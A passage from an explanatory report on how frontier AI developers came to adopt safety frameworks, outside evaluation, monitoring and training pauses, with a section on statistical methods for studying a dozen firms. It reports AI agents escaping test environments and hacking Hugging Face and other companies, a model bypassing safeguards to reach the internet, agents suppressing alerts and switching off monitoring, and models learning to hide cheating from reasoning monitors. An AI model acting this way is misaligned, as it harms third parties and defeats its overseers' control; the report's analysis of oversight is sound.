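| Outside evaluation | March 2023 | OpenAI | Reports outside tests of GPT-4 | No law |
| Outside evaluation | Aug 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Agree to let a US government institute test models before release | Voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 |
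| Outside evaluation | Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Outside evaluators report on its internal data | Break-ins by AI models; Anthropic's September pledge |
| Outside evaluation | Nov 2026 | OpenAI | Signs agreements with four assessors | Break-ins; rival's pledge; White House accord |
| Outside evaluation | Dec 2026 | Six companies | Agree to hire an external auditor by 31 December | White House accord |
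| Monitoring | Sept 2024 | OpenAI | Tests a monitor on its o1 models' reasoning | Own research |
| Monitoring | May 2025 | Anthropic | Screens Claude Opus 4 for help with biological weapons | Own research; own framework |
| Monitoring | Oct 2026 | OpenAI | Reports tests of its monitors against past incidents | Break-ins; agents that disabled monitoring |
| Pause | Feb 2019 | OpenAI | Holds back the full GPT-2 until November | Own fear of misuse; no law |
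| Pause | Aug 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Report pausing some training | Break-ins by their own models |
| Pause | Sept 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses most work on its most capable models; shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | New escape; researchers' concerns |
| Pause | Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Delays training its next model | Summer's break-ins; Anthropic cites no specific incident |

The dates rule out some explanations but can't establish that one event caused another. California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025, so the law cannot have forced anyone to publish a framework in 2023, although a company may have acted early because it expected such laws. The last column omits customers because there is little public evidence of what they required.

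### Frameworks before the law required them

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply when it finds them. For example, a developer may promise that if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, it will put safeguards in place before release to protect the model from theft and block requests for such help.

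Anthropic called its 2023 framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea came partly from a nonprofit now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and had urged developers to adopt such policies. Governments were asking for something similar. In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Before a summit that November, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies.

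At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs that month. The deadline probably determined the timing, since they are unlikely to have picked the same month by chance. They might still have published eventually without the promise, which carried no penalty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, and several companies that had signed the promise were not among them.

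The frameworks of 2023 came before the Seoul promise, so it can't explain them. Developers probably adopted them mainly because they were concerned about dangerous models and had research on what to test for. In May 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, had published a paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. But expected regulation is a serious alternative explanation. A company that writes its own rules early can hope that legislators will copy them, and legislators largely did.

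### What changed once the law required them

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks since August 2025. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

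Most leading developers already had frameworks, so the laws did little to increase adoption. They mainly made it more expensive to ignore a framework, and even then the fines are small for the largest companies. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. That is 81,000 times the maximum fine. Developers probably worry more about the bad publicity and lawsuits that might follow a violation.

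Fining developers for breaking their own promises can also discourage them from making precise ones. A developer can break the promise "we will stop training if the model passes this test" but not "we may consider stopping, as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already used vague language like this for important actions, so SB 53 did not create the problem, but it gives developers little reason to fix it.

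Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If other developers do the same, the law may bind them only to cautiously worded frameworks and leave their more ambitious commitments voluntary.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment for each criterion from across the frameworks would have scored 54%. The table gives this "peer ceiling" for each part of the assessment.

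| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The gaps suggest different obstacles hold back different safety practices. A company can appoint a risk executive, involve its internal auditors or copy a rival's policy without a scientific breakthrough. Yet the median score for having a risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The companies that scored zero probably lacked a strong enough reason to act. Even the best commitments on risk analysis scored only 39%, which may mean nobody yet knows how to do it well. More research would help with risk analysis, while a regulator or a large customer could do more to improve governance.

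These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company with a modest framework may take more precautions than it promises. The researchers also had to use their own judgement in scoring. They found that some developers had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic originally pledged in its policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version of the policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

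Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will determine the pace of development and the world may become less safe. It also said that it sometimes could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

The first argument fits the decision rule, since a developer loses much less by pausing when its rivals pause too. But these are Anthropic's stated reasons, and the change also suited its commercial interests, because the pledge was becoming more likely to cost it money as models approached the thresholds.

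SB 53 had been in force for less than two months. Under that law, a developer may weaken its framework but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. This addresses the complaint about unexplained changes.

### The break-ins of 2026 and the pauses that followed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

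Other developers soon reported similar events, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 July, Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. *Path to Astra* (2026) later described the pause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, a model inside OpenAI bypassed its safeguards and gained internet access. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its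 capable models, at what it called a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. It also shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month.

Pauses had previously been rare. The incidents are the best explanation for those in August and September, because they showed that the companies' own test environments could leak, which made the expected loss from carrying on look larger. The strongest rival explanation is fear of legal consequences. Hugging Face or a government could sue, and the European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin in August.

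Publicity seems to have contributed more to disclosure than the laws already in force. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly, mostly by death or injury. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that OpenAI's trouble led Anthropic to check its own records.

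Employees played a clearer role in stopping GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted it because company researchers raised safety concerns. But OpenAI was dealing with a new escape at the time, and its managers might have given the same warning less weight a year earlier.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking unfair competition law, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, cites 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. Bonk's (2026) *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants a court to impose monitoring and secure test environments, as well as penalties of $2,500 per violation. At one violation per incident,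 the penalties would total only $200,000, though the state may count violations differently. Court-ordered monitoring and secure test environments would matter much more. The suit came too late to explain the earlier pauses, but it may affect what OpenAI does next.

Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). He denied that any specific incident had prompted the delay and said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

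The framework can't be the reason, since Anthropic had, nine months earlier, dropped its pledge to pause. Amodei's stated motive may be sincere, but METR had also just reported that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI itself explained much of the acceleration. Amodei was also calling for laws that would restrict every developer, and a chief executive is more persuasive about such laws if his own company has already slowed down.

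Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of work by delaying pretraining of its next frontier Claude model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects and kept selling its current models. According to ABC News, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Amodei still called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

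### Letting outsiders in

Outside testing started well before any law on frontier AI. METR, then part of another nonprofit, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute access to new models before release. But testing a model is much less intrusive than auditing a company, and developers kept control of the terms of the testing.

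*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which the researchers call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The researchers say neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Some of them work for organisations that carry out such evaluations and would gain if audits became more common. Their description of current practice is still plausible, because developers usually negotiated each evaluation privately and could influence its scope, timing and publication.

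In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise in response, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff for its report on the speed of development. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

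- Apollo Research looks for signs that models would covertly work against their developers, and checks whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish what it finds.

The assessors have less access than an employee would. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors could ask to speak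 to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

The programme still goes further than the investigation after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days on site for that investigation and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which gives it a reason to be critical, but the investigators had acknowledged the weakness of the AI agents. For the new programme, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its access, so readers can judge how far to trust its conclusions.

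The break-ins best explain why these promises came in 2026, and rivalry helps explain why Altman's resembled Amodei's so closely. The main alternative explanation is pressure from the White House. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a voluntary accord that included outside assessment of their safety controls. Altman had already made his promise, so the accord can't have caused it, though the companies may have known that something similar was coming.

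The accord fits what OpenAI delivered. In November, OpenAI linked the assessments to the accord, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention Altman's stronger promise. ITPro says that political pressure forced the company to act, while Mowshowitz says that nobody was forcing it to. "Forced" is too strong for a voluntary accord, but a company that has signed one with a president has a reason to be seen complying. California's lawsuit was filed on the day of OpenAI's announcement, so it cannot have prompted agreements that the company must have negotiated earlier, though OpenAI may have expected the suit.

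The companies that signed the accord have since set deadlines for it. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Missing these deadlines may embarrass a company but would not break a law.

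Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by mid-September they had been cooperating on safety for several weeks. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight and are using FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, as their model. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. The AI body would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Unless the companies let it impose real sanctions, it could end up like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years.

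### Monitoring what models write and do

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. A second model can read this text and alert staff if it contains, for example, a plan to cheat on a task. Developers also monitor actions, such as the commands an agent runs on a computer.

The practice of monitoring models' reasoning owes a lot to developers' own research. OpenAI tested a monitor on the reasoning of its o1 models in 2024. In a March 2025 paper, its researchers showed that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught much more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. They also found that when they trained a model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Researchers from several developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then jointly urged the industry to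 keep models' reasoning readable.

Commercial benefit is the strongest competing explanation. A model that cheats on programming tasks is a poor product, so monitoring can pay for itself by exposing faults. When OpenAI released its first o1 models, it hid their full reasoning from customers, and its reasons included competitive advantage and the option to monitor that reasoning. Both reasons called for much the same decision, so it is hard to tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

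Monitoring did not prevent the events of 2026. California alleges that before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, although it had assured the public of constant oversight. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

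OpenAI responded by testing its monitors further. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an October publication in which the company tried them on recorded and simulated incidents, some involving agents that attempted to evade or disable the monitors. The next month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out precautions for each stage, from closed environments during research to close monitoring when employees use a model. Research probably explains why monitoring began, but the incidents better explain why OpenAI focused so much on monitoring its own agents.

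### Did more safety research lead to earlier adoption?

Research can make a safety practice easier to adopt. An early version of Anthropic's system for checking requests and answers for help with biological weapons blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. Early in 2025, the company's researchers described an improved version that increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points and computing use by about 24%. Anthropic introduced such a system with Claude Opus 4 that May.

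Other practices have more mixed origins. The nonprofit METR did much to develop the idea behind safety frameworks, and Redwood Research, also a nonprofit, published influential work in 2023 on supervising models that might try to subvert their developers' controls. Developers with their own safety researchers were probably better able to understand and use this outside work.

There is no good public measure of how much each developer spends on safety research, so any test of its effect is rough. The first three developers to publish safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all published a lot of safety research by 2023. Meta had one of the largest general AI research groups but published its framework only as the Seoul deadline arrived. This suggests that safety research matters more than AI research in general.

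The order among the first three fits less well. Google DeepMind had a safety team years before Anthropic existed, and its researchers led the 2023 paper on evaluating extreme risks, yet its framework came eight months after Anthropic's. The comparison also can't separate the effect of research from that of leaders' beliefs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with AI safety as a central aim. They would probably have paid for safety research and published a framework early even if the research and the framework had not influenced each other.

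### What customers and insurers ask for

Business customers often ask AI suppliers for information security certification, which helps protect their own data. They have less reason to pay for protection against the dangers that frontier frameworks cover, because those dangers fall largely on other people. OpenAI's test, for example, harmed Hugging Face as a third party rather than as a customer.

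Customers have trouble judging whether a model is safe enough for their purposes. A manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots may need a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the whole system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through this example with an invented robotics company in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They concluded that customers would benefit from a component safety case, which would cover the general-purpose model and fit into the customer's own argument, but that frontier developers do not make these available. The closest example was a possible case from Google DeepMind about models that might secretly pursue goals of their own.

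Without a component safety case, customers can't see that a model is safer, so its developer can't charge more for it. Developers may be failing to offer these safety cases because customers haven't insisted on them, or because a written argument could be used against them in court. There is little direct evidence for either explanation. A large buyer could test the first by making a safety case a condition of its next contract.

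Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of frontier developers in procurement, especially for health and defence. But at least one government buyer has wanted fewer restrictions. Early in 2026, the US Department of Defense pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February, the government told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department moved to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the department, which it said included similar protections.

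Anthropic kept a restriction, and lost a major customer over it, in the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause. The two decisions concerned different risks, so they do not contradict each other, but they are hard to explain by sales alone. A developer with less money or more government business might have dropped the restriction.

Ordinary users also push against restrictions. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems, that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many others, and that the company would relax the limits. Lawsuits put pressure on the company in the other direction. A year later, according to the Associated Press, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they said the chatbot had caused to children and adults.

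Privacy can also conflict with monitoring. Some business customers want a developer to delete their requests immediately, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer this to certain customers. This protects trade secrets but leaves fewer records for anyone investigating misuse.

Insurers could demand safeguards on behalf of people who are not customers. A developer has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $200 billion of damage, and a $50 million safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard would prevent $200 million in expected damage but save the developer at most $10 million in expected losses.

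Expected harm to society = 0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million

Expected loss to the developer = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

Society would gain from the safeguard, but the developer would not buy it. If the law required $100 billion of insurance, an insurer would have to charge about $100 million to cover the risk. An insurer that could verify the safeguard might waive most of that premium, and the developer would then save money by installing it.

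*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) analyses this argument in detail. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents, so insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. Trout sees considerable potential for insurers to reduce harm from frontier AI, but expects little of it to be realised without a carefully designed legal mandate. He prefers a specialised insurer that covers several developers for catastrophes and is ideally owned by them. He works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research.

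Insurers have so far shown some reluctance to cover AI risks, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect the safeguards against it. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have asked regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to settle these requests quickly.

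## How to study a dozen firms

In a study of a dozen frontier developers, one unusual company can decide the result, though it would hardly matter in a survey of thousands of firms. This is the small-numbers problem. Several causes are hard to separate when there are few firms and they influence each other. Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how severe the problem is and which study designs can still work.

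### What twelve firms can't show

A researcher might record three yes-or-no drivers for each developer: whether it does safety research, whether a law requires the practice, and whether a large customer asks for it. These can combine in eight ways, so twelve developers average 1.5 per combination. To measure the effect of safety research, the researcher would have to compare developers that do it with developers that don't but that face the same law and similar customers. There may be only one developer in each group, or none.

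Real developers are even less helpful because their traits tend to go together. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on safety promises made from 2023 onwards. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all six had signed in the first round, in July 2023. Inflection AI was the only non-member to sign in that round, and it scored lower than the six. Separating the effect of membership from that of signing early therefore depends on Inflection alone, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

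With so few firms, the probit model can fail to produce a usable estimate. Suppose all five developers with a safety research team have adopted a practice, compared with three of the seven others. If the weight on research gives developers with a team a score of 2, the chance that all five adopt is 89% under the model. A score of 3 raises it to 99%, and a higher score always fits slightly better. So the weight on research has no finite estimate, even though the association is strong, and the software will either print an enormous number or drop research from the model.

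Ordinary significance tests can also mislead when a law or an event affects only a few firms, even if there are many others to compare them with. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a treatment that had no effect, with 100 untreated units for comparison. A common test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate had a rate of 84% with one treated unit and 15% with five. The test relies on an estimate of how much treated units vary, which can't be made from a single unit.

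A permutation test deals with this by calculating how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the observed one. Say a law covers two of five developers. Over the next year those two adopt four and three new practices, while the others adopt two, one and none, so the averages differ by 2.5. The test assumes that the law had no effect and was equally likely to cover any of the ten possible pairs of developers. Only the actual pair gives a difference as large as 2.5, so the p-value is 1/10. With only five firms, the p-value can't be lower than this, so the result can't meet the usual 5% threshold.

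In general, when a law covers k of N developers, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is

1 / (number of ways to choose k from N)

| Developers covered | Ways to choose them | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 of 12 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 4 of 12 | 495 | 0.002 |
| 12 of 12 | 1 | 1 |

If a law covers all twelve developers at once, the p-value is always 1, however much they change. A researcher can still compare them before and after the law, but anything else that happened at the same time could explain the change.

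### Why counting more practices adds little

An obvious remedy is to record more about each firm. Ten practices at twelve developers make 120 observations. But a developer that tests its models carefully probably also monitors them carefully, so the tenth practice adds little to what the researcher learned from the first nine. A standard formula corrects for this:

Effective sample = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

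Here n is the number of firms, m the number of practices at each, and ρ the correlation between two practices at the same firm. With ρ = 0.5, the 120 observations are worth

120 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 22

At this correlation, adding practices soon stops helping, because twelve firms can never be worth more than 24 independent observations. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, and the resulting 780 scores would be worth just under 24. Wang and colleagues gave 480 scores to 16 companies, and these would be worth 31. Nobody knows the true correlation, and if it were 0.1, the 120 observations would be worth 63. Adding months usually helps less than adding practices, because a developer with a safety framework in March nearly always still has one in April. Forty monthly observations of each of twelve firms, with ρ = 0.9, are worth about 13.

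The formula also assumes that the developers decide independently, but they copy each other, as OpenAI did when it matched Anthropic's promise to let evaluators work inside the company. The same formula can allow for this. If the correlation between any two developers is 0.3, twelve of them provide only as much information as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 2.8 independent firms. Copying also makes it harder to measure a law's effect by comparing developers. If a law makes some developers adopt a practice and the rest imitate them, the gap between the groups narrows and the comparison underestimates the law's effect.

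However, the formula applies only to a driver that is the same for all of a developer's practices, such as the size of its safety team. A law, by contrast, may require some practices and not others. The researcher can then compare the required practices with the others within each developer, which cancels out whatever makes that developer generally careful. A high correlation between practices helps here because more of the variation between developers cancels out.

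### Comparing practices, firms and dates

The researcher can build a panel, a table with a row for each developer, practice and quarter, and record whether the developer had the practice and whether a law required it. The researcher can then use the differences in when the laws take effect. The EU's duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The researcher can also use the size threshold in California's SB 53, under which only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework.

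The calculation is a triple difference, as in the study of Bangladeshi garment workers. The invented figures below are changes in the share of practices adopted, in percentage points.

| | Practices the law requires | Other practices |
|---|---|---|
| Developers the law covers | +40 | +15 |
| Other developers | +15 | +10 |

(40 − 15) − (15 − 10) = 20 points

The first subtraction removes any general increase in caution at the covered developers, and the second removes the effect of anything that made the required practices spread faster at all developers, such as a cheaper method.

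This design could test whether SB 53 led developers to disclose more about how they use their models internally. It would be less useful for testing whether the law led them to adopt frameworks, because most leading developers already had one. The comparison group is the design's weak point, because the European and Californian laws cover largely the same big developers, and the companies they leave out tend to be smaller or to sell elsewhere. Developers may also change their practices before a law takes effect, so the researcher should record both the date it passed and the date it took effect. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich warn that some recent methods for laws with different starting dates still give too many false alarms when few units are treated.

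### Borrowing evidence from other industries

Penalised regression keeps the probit model from breaking down by penalising extreme weights. When a logit model compares two groups, one common version amounts to adding half an adopter and half a non-adopter to each group. Among firms with a research team, five adopters out of five become 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Among those without one, three out of seven become 3.5 out of 8, or 44%. The estimated effect of a research team is therefore 48 percentage points, down from a raw difference of 57. The estimate is now finite, but the added halves clearly affect it because the groups are so small.

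Bayesian regression instead starts from a prior, meaning the range of effects that the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data. The prior can come from other industries. Suppose studies of pollution suggest that a legal duty raises adoption by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 5, while data on twelve AI developers suggest 30 points, with a standard error of 25. The combined estimate gives each figure a weight of one over its squared standard error:

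(5/5² + 30/25²) / (1/5² + 1/25²) = 6 points

The data on AI developers have hardly changed the estimate. If the researcher trusted the older studies less and gave them a standard error of 25 too, the estimate would be 17.5 points.

A calculation like this can show whether the evidence from AI developers is strong enough to change a belief about regulation, research or customers based on other industries. But the researcher still has to make a difficult judgment about how closely a German manufacturer buying a filter resembles OpenAI hiring an assessor, which the calculation can't settle. The prior also carries over the biases of the surveys behind it. The researcher should therefore publish results for several priors, including a vague one, so that readers can see how much the answer depends on the evidence from AI developers.

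### Reshuffling the firms

A permutation test like the one for five developers needs only a list of which developers a law or agreement covers and an outcome measured the same way for every developer. Researchers could use it to test whether the frameworks of developers that signed the EU's code of practice improved more afterwards than the frameworks of those that did not.

*Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (Hagemann, 2018) presents a related test that also works for yes-or-no outcomes. The test performed well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups. There are 20 ways to choose three groups from six, so a basic permutation test could just reach the 5% significance level. But Hagemann's groups are large, and a developer would count as one only if the researcher had many observations of it that were not too closely related.

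Permutation tests assume that the law could equally well have covered any of the developers, but SB 53 covers developers based on their revenue, and large developers might have improved faster anyway. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, warns that such tests perform badly when the treated groups are systematically larger or smaller than the rest. A low p-value would then be good evidence that large and small developers differ, but not that the law caused the difference.

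When an event affects a single developer, a researcher can compare that developer with a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of other developers that closely matched it before the event, and see whether the two diverge afterwards. To judge whether a divergence is unusual, the researcher repeats the calculation for each of the other developers as if it had been the one affected. One candidate for this method is the American government's decision in February 2026 to tell its agencies to stop using Claude. If customer demand matters, Anthropic might have relaxed other practices after losing such a large buyer over its restrictions.

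With eleven other developers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 8%. *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) has a similar shortage of comparisons, so it also tests false, earlier start dates for the rules. A more serious problem is that an average of other firms can't match one at the top of the ranking. Anthropic's framework scored 34% in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's 33% and the next one 24%. A synthetic Anthropic based on such scores would consist almost entirely of OpenAI. But OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Department of Defense, so the study would be comparing a developer that had lost a customer with the one that had gained it.

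### Looking for combinations

In the invented metal shop, no single driver was enough to bring about adoption. Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in 1987, is a method for finding combinations that are. The researcher codes each driver and the outcome as yes or no, lists the combinations that occur, marks those in which every firm adopted, and uses logic to simplify the list. For the metal shop, the result would be regulation combined with either customer demand or research. A regression that only adds up the drivers' separate effects could miss that they work in combination.

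For AI developers, the method could help find which combinations of safety research, legal duties and government customers go with letting outside evaluators in. Its weakness is that it finds patterns in noise. Spread twelve developers over the eight combinations, with one developer in four of them and two in each of the other four, and let every developer toss a coin to decide whether to adopt. The expected number of combinations that contain only adopters is

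4 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 3

A researcher could present all three as recipes for adoption. As a check, *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016) proposes generating many random datasets of the same size and structure and seeing how often the method finds a recipe in them. The results also depend on how the researcher codes each firm. If a combination contains only one developer and the researcher has misread its policy, correcting the mistake may eliminate the recipe.

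### Tracing one decision

Process tracing examines a single decision closely instead of comparing firms. For each piece of evidence, the researcher estimates how likely it would be if one explanation were true and how likely if a rival explanation were true. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio. If the pieces of evidence are independent,

Posterior odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

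Meta, for example, published a safety framework in February 2025. One explanation is that it had promised to at the Seoul summit. The rival explanation is that it would have published around then anyway, because three competitors already had frameworks. Someone who favors neither explanation would start with odds of 1, meaning that the two are equally likely.

The first piece of evidence is that Meta published in February, the month of the deadline. If it published because of its promise, the chance of it publishing that month was perhaps 60%. If it was following its competitors, it could have published in any month over about a year, so the chance was perhaps 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6.

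The second piece of evidence lowers the odds. Stelling and colleagues list six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had still not published a framework. The probability of that many broken promises is, say, 30% if the promise influenced firms and 60% if it didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The posterior odds are 1 × 6 × 0.5 = 3, or a 75% probability that Meta published because of the promise.

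A critic might object that the company could have chosen February even if its promise had not influenced it, because the Paris summit that month guaranteed some publicity. The critic therefore puts the chance of a February date at 40% under the rival explanation.

| Assumptions | Prior odds | Date | Other signatories | Posterior odds | Probability that the promise was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
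| Original | 1 | 0.60 / 0.10 = 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 75% |
| The summit attracted publicity | 1 | 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The same, with a sceptical prior | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 27% |

The two pieces of evidence are too weak to settle the question, because changing one assumption makes the rival explanation slightly more likely. An internal draft from before the Seoul summit would be much more informative, because such an early draft would be hard to explain if the promise was the reason.

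Collecting more evidence doesn't remove the problem if the researcher guesses how strong each piece is. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, give an example with twelve pieces of evidence. Nine favour the main explanation, including an incriminating memo. If the memo has a likelihood ratio of 50 and each other piece has a ratio of 5 for the side it supports, the combined evidence favours the main explanation by 156,250 to 1. If the memo's ratio is 2 and the others are 1.5, the combined evidence favours it by only about 15 to 1.

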